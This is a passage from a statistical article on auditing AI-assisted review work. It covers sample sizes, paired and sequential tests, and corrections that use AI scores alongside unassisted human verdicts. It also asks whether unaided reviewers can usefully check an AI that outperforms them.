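where S1 and S2 are the two sensitivities. This gives about 290. To collect that many, each group needs about 5,800 items if prevalence is 5%, and about 41,000 if it is 0.7%, which is close to the rate at which screening finds breast cancers. The MASAI trial, with about 53,000 women in each group, was not extravagantly large.

Smaller effects require much larger samples. If the assistant lowers sensitivity from 80% to 75%, each group needs about 1,090 faulty items to detect this, or nearly 22,000 items if 5% are faulty. A typical audit of a few hundred items will therefore miss a fall of this size, and "no significant difference" in such an audit is not evidence that the assistant is harmless.

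The two groups needn't be the same size. If 10% of items go to unaided reviewers, the assisted group is nine times as large, and about 144 faulty items in the unaided group are enough to detect the ten-point fall. But the evaluator must then also know the true status of about 1,300 faulty assisted items.

An evaluator can skip the reference standard for passed items and compare only how many confirmed faults each group reports per 1,000 items, but this needs a much larger sample. In the introductory example, 5% of items are faulty, and unaided reviewers correctly reported faults in 4.5% of items and assisted reviewers in 4%. Detecting that difference from the reports alone takes about 25,500 items per group. If the evaluator knows which items are faulty, they can compare sensitivities of 90% and 80% instead, which takes about 3,900 items per group. Using the reports alone takes more than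 six times as many items because one group may happen to contain more faults than the other, and the evaluator can't tell this apart from a difference in skill.

Measuring how much the assistant increases misses among the faults it overlooks also takes many items. In the earlier split-sample example, these were a fifth of all faults, and unaided reviewers missed 40% of them while assisted reviewers missed 55%. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 170 such faults in each group. If 5% of items have faults, only 1% have faults of this kind, so each group needs about 17,000 items, even though the effect is large.

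### Judging the same items both ways

An audit needs fewer items if the same items are judged both with and without the assistant. Faults that both reviews catch or both miss don't show which method is better, so *McNemar's test* uses only the faults that only one review catches. If the assistant made no difference, about half of these would be caught only with it and about half only without it.

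Suppose again that sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, and the two reviews disagree on 20% of faulty items. The unaided review alone then catches 15% and the assisted review alone catches 5%. With d for the share of faulty items on which they disagree, the number of faulty items needed is

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − (S1 − S2)²)]² / (S1 − S2)²

The audit sample must contain about 155 items. Reviews with and without the assistant would disagree on about 31 of them, with 23 caught only without the assistant and 8 only with it. Tossing a fair coin 31 times would give a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. Another formula, in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, gives a sample of about 148.

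At a prevalence of 5%, the paired audit needs 3,100 items and 6,200 reviews. Two separate groups would need 11,600 items and as many reviews. The saving depends on how often the two reviews disagree:

| Share of faulty items on which the reviews disagree | Faulty items needed |
|---|---|
| 10% (the minimum for a ten-point fall) | 76 |
| 20% | 155 |
| 38% (if their errors are independent) | 296 |

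When the errors are independent, pairing does not reduce the number of faulty items each group must review, although both groups can still use the same items. Pairing helps most when both reviewers find the same faults hard, because comparing them on the same items then removes a source of noise. In blind double review, this overlap is a problem because shared errors go undetected.

Nobody knows the rate of disagreement before the audit starts, so the evaluator can begin with a guess, measure the rate partway through and adjust the final sample size. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* develops this approach. The required size also depends on the test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional test, the version most cautious about small samples, has considerably less power than the standard one, so it needs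 more pairs.

### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

Many organisations audit a set share of their work, such as 10%. But when a sample is a small part of the pool, its precision depends on the number of items in it and hardly at all on the size of the pool. The Future Society/IEEE guide makes this its first point about sample size. For example, a sample of 400 documents will almost always include at least one instance of anything that occurs in 0.75% of the pool, whether the pool contains 50,000 documents or 50 million.

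A fixed percentage gives small pools too little checking and large pools more than they need.

| Passed items | Size of a 10% audit | Fault rate that a clean audit rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.9% |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.003% |

In each row, a clean audit rules out 29 or more faults. A percentage therefore makes sense if the organisation cares about the total number of faults it lets through rather than the rate. If each fault could kill somebody, 29 faults are as bad in a million items as in a thousand. But few organisations that choose 10% have done this calculation, and in most kinds of work nobody would pay for 100,000 extra reviews to lower the upper limit on the fault rate from 0.1% to 0.003%.

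Setting the sample as a percentage also fails to account for how rare the faults are. American laboratories have to rescreen 10% of the cervical smears they first read as negative. A CDC table of rescreening studies includes a laboratory where random samples over 15 years found possible abnormalities in 0.3–0.7% of such smears. At a rate of 0.5%, a laboratory with 5,000 negative smears a year would rescreen 500 and find two or three faults, so it would take years to notice that its miss rate had doubled. Federal inspections used even smaller samples. The inspectors' contractor rescreened at least 0.1% of a laboratory's annual volume, with a minimum of 100 slides, and 100 negative slides would usually contain no faults. These inspections could identify a disastrous laboratory, but they could not rank ordinary ones.

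The audit sample for the Texas school tests is larger than a statewide estimate needs. In spring 2024, people marked a random 9.6% of answers, or about 930,000. The agency can justify a sample that large only because it needs separate results for each question and each group of pupils.

### When a few reviewers supply most of the verdicts

All the calculations so far treat each review as a separate piece of evidence. But reviews by the same person resemble each other, because some people are better at the job or trust the assistant more. Twenty-nine verdicts from one careless reviewer say a lot about that reviewer and much less about reviewers in general. To allow for this, evaluators multiply the sample size by the *design effect*:

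design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of faulty items each reviewer judges, and ρ (rho) measures how similar one reviewer's results are to each other. It ranges from 0, if the chance of catching a fault doesn't depend on the reviewer, to 1, if each reviewer either catches every fault or misses every fault.

Suppose ρ is 0.05, and separate groups of people do the assisted and unaided reviews. If each person judges 29 faulty items, the design effect is 2.4, so each group needs about 700 faulty items instead of 290, and 24 reviewers instead of 10. If each person judges only 5 faulty items, the design effect is 1.2, and each group needs only about 350 faulty items but 70 reviewers.

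Having the same ten reviewers judge more items can't make up for having too few reviewers. If verdicts by the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.05, ten reviewers can never provide more information than 10 / 0.05 = 200 independent verdicts, however many items they judge. The same arithmetic limits a panel of nine AI judges to the value of about two independent ones.

The easiest way to limit the effect of differences between reviewers is to have each one work both with and without the assistant, on randomly assigned items. A careless reviewer then lowers both averages, so the difference between them changes little. Reviewers still vary in how they respond to the assistant, so the audit still needs a reasonable number of them.

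Items can also form clusters. If a chatbot takes a wrong date from one website and repeats it in 40 answers, those answers contain little more than one independent error. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* warns that its audit formula may fail when documents share an author or come from related prompts. An evaluator can count each such group as one item, or sample groups first and then pick one item from each sampled group.

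### Checking the results too often

A year-long audit produces a new figure every week. Managers who test for a difference each time they look, and stop at the first significant result, are more likely to get a false alarm than those who test once. If the assistant makes no difference, a single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With five equally spaced tests on the accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%.

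Extending an audit sample after it fails makes a bad pool more likely to pass. An evaluator who finds one fault in 299 items, where a zero-fault plan allows none, may extend the sample to 473, where the table of plans allows one. Used alone, each plan would pass a pool with a 1% fault rate no more than 5% of the time. Used one after the other, they would pass it 7.6% of the time, and a further extension to 628 items raises this to 9.3%. A pass reached by repeated extension therefore doesn't give 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1%.

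Evaluators can still look early if they plan for it. The simplest method is to divide the 5% risk of error among the looks, so that five looks get 1% each. A zero-fault test at the 1% level needs 459 items instead of 299. Methods designed for accumulating data, which are routine in medical trials, need fewer items because they account for the overlap between successive looks.

Dividing the 5% also works for an organisation that tests several teams at once and wants to be confident about all of them together. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) does this for ten search methods, allowing each a 0.5% chance of error. For a limit of 1%, a clean audit then takes 528 items per method. This is less than twice the number needed to test one method alone, but the organisation has to find 5,280 items in all.

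## Getting more from a limited number of unassisted reviews

Unassisted reviews are expensive, but an AI can score every item at little cost. An evaluator can have the AI score everything and have people review a random subset without seeing the scores. The subset shows how far off the AI's average is, and the evaluator adjusts the overall figure by that amount. This method, which statisticians call *two-stage sampling*, can give a more precise estimate than the human reviews alone, and it doesn't require the AI to be accurate.

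### Correcting the AI's average

Suppose an organisation wants to know how many of 10,000 chatbot answers contain a fault. An AI flags 400 of them, or 4%, but 500 are actually faulty. The AI flagged 300 of the faulty answers and missed 200, and its other 100 flags are false alarms. People then review a random 1,000 answers without the AI. For simplicity, assume they make no mistakes and the sample matches the proportions of the whole collection exactly.

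| | AI flags the answer | AI passes the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

In the sample of 1,000 answers, people report 50 faults and the AI flags 40 answers, so the AI's figure is 1 percentage point too low. Adding this to the AI's 4% gives the true rate, 5%. A real sample wouldn't match the true rate so exactly, but the corrected estimate would fall within about 1.0 point of it 95% of the time. The margin from the human reviews alone would be about 1.3 points.

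In symbols:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ [f + (A/π) × (Y − f)]

The sum runs over all N items. For each item, f is the AI's score (here 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass), and Y is the unassisted verdict on the same scale. A is 1 if a person reviewed the item and 0 if not, and π is the item's chance of being in the human sample.

The method works even with a bad AI because the evaluator sets π and therefore knows it exactly. For example, a faulty answer that the AI passed might have a 10% chance of human review. It adds 1/0.1, or 10, to the sum if somebody reviews it and 0 otherwise, so on average it adds 1, which is the human verdict. The AI's score cancels out on average whatever it is, so a useless AI makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

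This approach has become popular under the name *prediction-powered inference*. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals for averages and many other quantities without assuming anything about the model. *PPI++* (2023) added an adjustable weight on the model's scores. The weight falls towards zero if the scores are poor, so the result is essentially never less precise than one from the human reviews alone.

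*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasises that the AI must not have learned from the same human verdicts that the evaluator uses to correct it. Otherwise it will seem more accurate on the reviewed items than it is on the rest, and the correction will be too small. The Texas marking engine would fail this condition because its makers retrained it on part of the sample used to measure it.

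The evaluator can use the verdicts of assisted reviewers as f, instead of scores from an AI working alone. The correction is then the average difference between unassisted and assisted verdicts. The same unassisted reviews improve the estimate of the fault rate and measure the assistant's net effect on what reviewers report.

### How many reviews this saves

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human reviews such a study needs. Let n* be the number it would need without any AI scores. If the AI scores N items and people review a share π of them, the result is as precise as n* ordinary human reviews when

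1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1 − R²)]

R² is the share of the variation in human verdicts that the AI's scores can predict. It is 0 if the scores predict none of the variation and 1 if they predict every verdict. The 1 in the square brackets represents the uncertainty that would remain if people reviewed all N items, and the other term is the uncertainty added by reviewing only some of them.

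Suppose n* is 200, the AI scores 2,000 items and R² is 0.7. Then 2,000/200 = 10, so ((1 − π)/π) × 0.3 must equal 9. That makes π equal to 1/31, and people need to review only 65 items. Other values of R² give these results:

| R² | Human reviews needed with 2,000 AI scores | Minimum with unlimited AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 60 |
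| 0.9 | 22 | 20 |

The last column is n* × (1 − R²). At an R² of 0.7, raising the number of AI-scored items from 2,000 to a million would save only about five more human reviews. An evaluator who can get 100 human reviews needs the AI to score only 400 items. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) found a similar rule of thumb for other kinds of study, including comparisons between two groups. The proportion of human reviews saved in these studies is roughly R².

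When faults are rare, R² can be low even if the AI is very accurate. In the example of 10,000 answers, the AI is right about 97% of them, but R² is only 0.43, because most of its correct verdicts are passes on sound answers, which anyone could have guessed given how rare faults are. Two-stage sampling could therefore save at most 43% of the human reviews.

The evaluator also has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and an overestimate leads to too few reviews. If the plan assumes 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, the 65 reviews are worth about 126 ordinary ones instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low R². She also treats human verdicts as the truth, so the corrected estimate leaves out any faults that unaided reviewers miss.

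### Correcting with the AI's error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an older correction from medical testing. The evaluator measures the AI's sensitivity and specificity on items that people have judged, and then calculates

fault rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, the AI has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98.95%. The formula gives (0.04 + 0.9895 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.9895 − 1), which is again 5%.

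The two corrections differ when the evaluator reuses old human reviews. Suppose the fault rate doubles to 10% the next month, while the AI's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The AI now flags about 6.9% of answers. Adding last month's correction of 1 point gives 7.9%, which is too low, whereas the formula gives the correct 10%. Lee and colleagues regard this as a major advantage of the formula, since organisations often collect human labels once and use them for a long time.

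But the AI's error rates can change too. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three AI judges that decided whether AI agents had completed tasks on websites. The judges recognised 84–88% of the successes among the shortest runs, but only 18–48% among the longest. An agent that takes more steps would therefore get an unfairly low score, and applying the same correction to every agent wouldn't fix this. In a simulation with four agents, such a correction was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Correcting each agent's score with a random human audit of its own runs kept the average error below 0.3 points.

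A fresh random sample is therefore still the safest choice, because it doesn't require the fault rate or the AI's error rates to stay constant. Lee and colleagues' formula is useful when new human reviews are impossible and there is good reason to think the AI's error rates haven't changed.

Their correction can also give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. They tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to improve precision. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both to improve precision when half of the items are faulty, and about 96% when 5% are.

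### Reviewing more where the AI is unsure

So far every item has had the same chance of human review. It seems wasteful to review items that are easy for the AI as often as items that are hard for it. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) proposed selecting items more often where the model is uncertain. The estimator stays the same, but each item has its own review probability π. An error found on an item with a 50% chance of review counts as two errors, and one found on an item with a 2% chance counts as fifty.

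Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items. The AI predicts human verdicts well in the first group (R² of 0.8) and poorly in the second (0.3). To match 200 ordinary reviews, the best plan uses 33 reviews from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Taking 150 from the first and 45 from the second also reaches the target, but requires 195 reviews.

That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because few evaluators would choose to spend most of their reviews where the AI is already reliable. By the same formula, giving every item an equal chance of review would take about 102 reviews, so the best plan saves only 8%. In Kim's examples, the largest saving over equal chances is 12.9%, for groups with R² values of 0.8 and 0.1, and the saving is barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

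Focusing on uncertain items can also backfire. Suppose that, in the example of 10,000 answers, the AI is unsure about 1,000 and confident about 9,000. It has missed 200 faults, 100 in each group, and all 100 of its false alarms are in the uncertain group. The organisation can do about 1,000 reviews.

| Share of unsure answers reviewed | Share of confident answers reviewed | 95% margin on the number of faults |
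|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | ±102 |
| 32% | 7.6% | ±80 |
| 91% | 1% | ±195 |

The last plan nearly doubles the margin of error. On average, reviewers see only one of the 100 faults that the AI confidently missed, and it counts as 100 in the estimate. There is a 37% chance that they see none, which makes the estimate about 100 faults too low. If reviewers never checked the confident answers, the estimate would always leave out those 100 faults, however many unsure answers they reviewed. This is a realistic worry, since more than half of the mistakes by Jain and colleagues' fact-checker were on sentences outside the uncertain group.

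In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) saw the same problem in American survey data. They trained a model on little data, so its uncertainty scores were poor, and sampling by those scores gave noisier estimates of a presidential candidate's approval than sampling everyone equally. They therefore mix the score-based selection probabilities with equal ones. They choose the mix using estimates of the model's errors, and move closer to equal sampling when those estimates may be unreliable. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) instead learn from the data how to turn uncertainty scores into selection probabilities.

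An AI's stated uncertainty may not help in choosing which items people should check. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, simulated three AI judges and compared ways of making that choice. Choosing items where the judges were unsure did about as well as choosing at random, and choosing items where they disagreed did markedly worse. A method that used earlier human labels to learn which items were hard to predict needed 10.4% fewer labels than random selection. Every item kept a minimum chance of selection.

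Even learning from a pilot sample takes a lot of data. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, giving every item the same chance of review produced a variance 7.7% above the ideal plan's. A plan that learned from a pilot sample was 7.6% above the ideal with 20,000 items, and still 1.8% above it with 500,000. Most organisations would therefore lose little by sampling every item with equal chance. Reviewing items with uncertain AI judgements makes more sense for finding and fixing faults than for counting them. An organisation can do this alongside a separate random sample, as Texas does.

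### Why the human reviews must be unassisted

All of these corrections depend on human verdicts that the AI hasn't influenced. If the people who reviewed the sample of 1,000 answers could see the AI's verdicts, they might pass 15 of the 20 faults it missed and accept 8 of its 10 false alarms.

| | Unassisted reviews | Assisted reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Faults reported in the sample | 50 | 43 |
| Correction to the AI's 4% | +1.0 point | +0.3 points |
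| Estimated fault rate | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 95% margin | ±1.0 point | ±0.5 points |
| Apparent R² | 0.43 | 0.83 |

The assisted reviews give a less accurate estimate that appears more precise. Its confidence interval, 3.8% to 4.8%, is half as wide but excludes the true rate of 5%. R² also appears to have almost doubled. An evaluator who put the higher R² into Kim's formula would conclude that even fewer human reviews were needed.

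Seeing a model's suggestions can change people's labels considerably. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* measured GPT-4's labels with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model misses labels and when it adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unassisted people, but 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Unassisted annotators found one theme, people basing health decisions on data, in 4 of 200 quotations, while assisted annotators found it in 19. Either figure could be closer to the truth, but only the unassisted labels could show how far people disagreed with GPT-4 when they hadn't seen its suggestions.

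One safeguard is to record a person's verdict before showing them the AI's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled what texts reveal about their writers, did this to prevent the model from swaying the first judgement. A later comparison of the human and model verdicts found some examples that people had overlooked and the model had caught. An evaluator who works this way should measure the AI against the person's first verdict, and can use the revised one to fix the item.

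### Stopping an audit early

An evaluator can also need fewer reviews by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, provided the method allows continuous checking from the start.

Election officials use such a method in *risk-limiting audits*, which compare a reported result with a random sample of paper ballots. If the reported result is wrong, there is a high probability, such as 95%, that the audit will lead to a full hand count that corrects it (*RiLACS*, 2021). If the reported result is right, officials can usually stop after a small sample. Texas began its first mandatory statewide audit of this kind in November 2026, for a Senate race with a margin of 12 percentage points (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*).

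In a simple version of the test, suppose the reported winner has 56% of the votes and the loser 44%. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and draws ballots at random. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by 0.56/0.5 = 1.12, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.44/0.5 = 0.88. If the race was really a tie, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, however many ballots the auditor draws. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance is even smaller. The auditor can therefore check the score after every ballot and confirm the result once it reaches 20. When the reported shares are correct, this takes about 415 ballots on average. With a margin of 2 points, it would take about 15,000.

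The same idea works for items that reviewers have passed. To show that fewer than 1% contain a fault, the evaluator can multiply the score by 0.999/0.99 for every sound item and by 0.1 for every fault, and stop when the score reaches 20.

| Faults found so far | Items needed with a size fixed in advance | Items needed when checking after every item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
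| 2 | 628 | 842 |

The sequential audit takes more items in each row, but the evaluator doesn't have to decide beforehand how many faults to allow. They can continue after finding a fault, and the chance of wrongly passing a bad pool stays below 5%.

To estimate a rate instead of testing a limit, an evaluator can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with, say, a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) traces the idea to Darling and Robbins (1967). Ameur and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated audits, checking the result after each of up to 3,000 items. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in 53.5% of the audits, while the confidence sequence did so in 99.5%.

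Gao and colleagues combine this with two-stage sampling, so that AI scores reduce the number of human labels needed and the evaluator can stop at any time. They estimated how often a DeepSeek model agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. Their method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best alternative that also allowed early stopping needed about 1,100. In simulations, the intervals remained valid even when all the AI judges were biased in the same direction or failed on the same items, because the random human checks corrected for the judges' errors.

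Being able to stop at any time requires more labels for the same precision, however. At the observed agreement rate of about 62%, a simple random sample with its size fixed in advance would reach the same width with about 360 human labels and no AI scores. In the simulations, about 2,000 labels gave an interval 5.4 points wide with continuous checking and 3.4 points wide without it. Fixing the sample size and looking once is better for an organisation that needs one estimate by a known date. Continuous checking is more useful when an early warning matters, for example if an assistant might be causing reviewers to miss many faults.

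Both methods also assume that the rate stays the same throughout the audit. If the organisation updates its chatbot or changes the assistant halfway through the year, it should start a new sequence, because the earlier reviews describe a system no longer in use.

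## Whether unaided reviewers can check an AI that outperforms them

Unassisted reviews are easiest to defend when people judge at least as well as the AI. Where the AI does better, using them as a check can look like asking a weaker student to mark a stronger one's exam. The argument for keeping them anyway has four premises:

1. Unaided people make their mistakes on different items from the AI.
2. On some items, they are right and the AI is wrong.
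3. Someone who examines a disagreement can recognise which verdict is right.
4. The faults found this way are worth the cost of finding them.

### Assisted reviewers often do better

An American court can rule for the creditor by default when a person being sued over a debt doesn't respond, but its staff should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues worked with the Los Angeles courts to build an AI assistant for this check (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). It recommends a finding on each requirement and quotes the supporting passages from the case file. The researchers trained 66 law students, randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, and gave them ten minutes per case. They compared 204 pairs of reviews, each with one assisted and one unaided.

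Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often than unaided students and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for unaided students, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students using it. The published rates imply that unaided students missed 22 of 89 defects and assisted students missed 14. Some of the 22 may reflect the time limit, because the software marked a requirement as satisfied if the student hadn't reached it.

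The reference standard in this study was the majority verdict of three research assistants, who each spent about 14 minutes on a case. The AI assistant therefore outperformed students working under time pressure, but it might not outperform reviewers who took more time. An organisation can give its auditors more time than its ordinary reviewers get, but the results then no longer show what ordinary reviewers would do without the AI assistant.

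Earlier research supports this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, people or AI, by 0.23. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites an example from that analysis in which people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI, covers 1,955 comparisons and finds a similar gain over people alone (0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35.

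Involving people in a decision that an AI makes better tends to lower accuracy, which is a good reason not to let unaided verdicts overrule the AI. They don't have to overrule it in an audit, because a disagreement only prompts someone to look again. Unaided people may still catch some of the AI's mistakes even when AI-supported work is better on average, as in the MASAI trial, where AI-supported screening had higher sensitivity. For example, Worledge and colleagues found that assisted students sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unaided students had judged correctly.

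### Items that only people get right

There is good evidence that people and AI systems make partly different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of clinicians and AI models did better than either alone because their errors tended to cancel out. Three other studies show how often unaided people were right where the AI was wrong.

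| Study | Only the AI right | Only people right | People's share of these split verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues (AI safety tasks) | 15.5% | 12.7% | 45% |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | about 28% | 8.9% | 24% |
| *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) | 36.0% | 14.6% | 29% |

The last row compares two fine-tuned models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management research pitches. The models were right on 63% of the pitches and the experts on 42%, but the experts were right on 13 of the 33 pitches that the models got wrong.

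These shares partly reflect luck. On yes-or-no questions, someone who tossed a coin would be right on half of the AI's errors, but also wrong on half of its correct answers. The last column accounts for both by taking the questions that only the person or only the AI got right, and showing the share that the person got right.

That figure falls as the AI improves, even if people stay as good as they were. Suppose unaided people are right on 40% of the items the AI gets wrong and on 90% of those it gets right. For 10,000 yes-or-no items, the results are:

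| AI's errors | Errors that people catch | Disagreements in which the AI is right | Disagreements to examine per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 800 | 800 | 2 |
| 500 | 200 | 950 | about 6 |
| 100 | 40 | 990 | about 26 |

An arbitrator settling the disagreements in the last row would soon learn to side with the AI. This would be right 96% of the time, but it would dismiss every error that people had caught. The 40% would probably fall too, since the errors a better AI still makes may be the ones that are hard for everyone.

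### Choosing which cases people judge

One response is to give people only the cases where they are likely to help. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked paid participants whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. In a first round, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers used the results to predict how well different divisions of labour would work, then tested five of them on new participants.

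| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, with the estimate simplified to three levels | 72.5% |
| AI where it is confident, people without its estimate elsewhere | 74.7% |
| AI where it is confident, people with its estimate elsewhere | 74.9% |

The AI alone was right on 73.3% of the statements. Unaided people did worse overall but better than the AI on the cases where it was unsure. When the AI's estimate was 50%, for example, people who saw it were right 62% of the time. Showing people the AI's estimate on the cases assigned to them raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. An organisation that divides work this way could therefore leave the human reviews unassisted with almost no loss of accuracy. It would still need to check a random sample of the cases the AI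 decides alone.

In a 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of using a much better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which was right on 86.4% of statements. The share of cases that should go to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over letting the AI decide everything fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. This estimate assumes that people would do as well on the statements where the new model is uncertain as on those where the old one was. If the new model is uncertain only about harder statements, the 0.4-point gain is an overestimate.

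The researchers also examined 20 statements that Sol had apparently got wrong. In 12 of them, the reference label was wrong or ambiguous. If that proportion holds generally, Sol's real error rate is nearer 5% than 14%. People who agree with a faulty label will seem to have caught a mistake by the AI.

### Settling a disagreement

If neither the reviewer nor the arbitrator can establish the truth, a disagreement shows only that two judgements differ. An audit can therefore find the AI's mistakes only if there is some way to establish the truth without trusting the better judge.

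In some tasks, a reviewer who is usually worse than the AI can still make a useful objection, because there is a way to check who is right. If a reviewer suspects that a program fails on an empty file, anyone can run it on one. A proof checker can test each step of a formal proof, even if nobody involved could have found the proof, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. In screening, later diagnoses eventually settle some disagreements. The Los Angeles court cases are easier to check, because a student who thinks the last payment date is wrong can point to the page that contradicts it. Finding that page may take a long search, but checking it takes seconds.

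Other tasks cannot be checked this way, or cannot be checked in time. No test can show whether a research pitch is interesting or a hiring shortlist is fair. Adding more reviewers shows how opinion is distributed, and an organisation may reasonably decide to use majority opinion as its standard. But by that standard, an AI that predicts the majority better than any individual can is the better judge, and a lone reviewer who disagrees with the majority has not found an error.

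In many disagreements, an expert could settle the matter but the available reviewer can't. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first estimated the probability of each of two answers. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. At the end they were right on about 74% of questions, no better than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. Their confidence in its answers rose during the research, even when the answers were wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support for it.

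These participants knew which answer came from the AI, so they weren't neutral arbitrators. An arbitrator who sees two unlabelled verdicts might search more evenly. But even with the source hidden, a non-expert may still be unable to tell a sound legal argument from one that only seems plausible.

Recchia and colleagues also suggest why some evidence that people can supervise AI systems that outperform them may be weaker than it looks. They reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in which people who could chat with a model outperformed both the model alone and people without it. On factual questions, participants did best when they didn't consult the model at all, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy doesn't require anyone to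 recognise the model's mistakes, and it beats the model or people alone only as long as people can answer some questions that the model can't.

### If unaided reviewers only guess

Suppose an AI checks 1,000 items, 50 of them faulty. It misses 5 faults and raises 38 false alarms, so it passes 917 items. Unaided reviewers who toss a coin for each item would report about 458 of those 917 as faulty, including two or three of the faults that the AI missed.

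If unaided reviewers have no way to find the right answer, their reports are worthless. They agree with the AI on half of the items whether it is right 95% of the time or 60%, so an audit wouldn't reveal a large drop in the AI's accuracy. An evaluator who used their verdicts to correct the AI's figures, as in two-stage sampling, would conclude that half of all items were faulty.

If a test can establish whether an item is faulty, checking the 458 reports would uncover two or three missed faults. Checking 458 randomly chosen items that the AI passed would uncover about as many. The reviewers' judgments therefore add nothing, and the organisation could save money by sending a random sample straight to the test. An audit sample can still measure the AI's miss rate when people can't judge the items at all, provided a test can.

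The audit can also reveal that unaided reviewers are guessing, even when no one knows the correct answers. Two blind reviewers who toss fair coins agree on about half of the items. If each instead reports faults at random on 5% of items, they agree on about 90.5%, but Cohen's kappa is still about zero. If unaided reviewers are guessing, any good results they get with assistance come from the AI, so their approval of its verdicts isn't a second check.

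The audit can't identify harm from the assistant in any useful sense, because the reviewers had no skill for it to undermine. By the strict definition, the assistant still causes two or three misses here, since coin flips would have caught those faults.

Reviewers can average 50% accuracy without guessing. Suppose people are right 90% of the time on half of the items but only 10% of the time on the other half, where a certain style of answer fools them. Two such reviewers would agree on 82% of items. If the organisation has some known answers, it can find out which half people judge well and whether the AI's mistakes fall there. Average accuracy alone is therefore a poor reason to abandon unaided reviews.

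### When an audit is worth its cost

An audit can prevent harm by catching individual misses, which the organisation then corrects, and by showing that the assistant makes reviewers miss more faults, which leads the organisation to change how it uses the assistant. It is worth the cost when

(faults caught directly + chance of harm × chance of detecting it × faults prevented by fixing it) × cost of a missed fault > cost of reviews and arbitration

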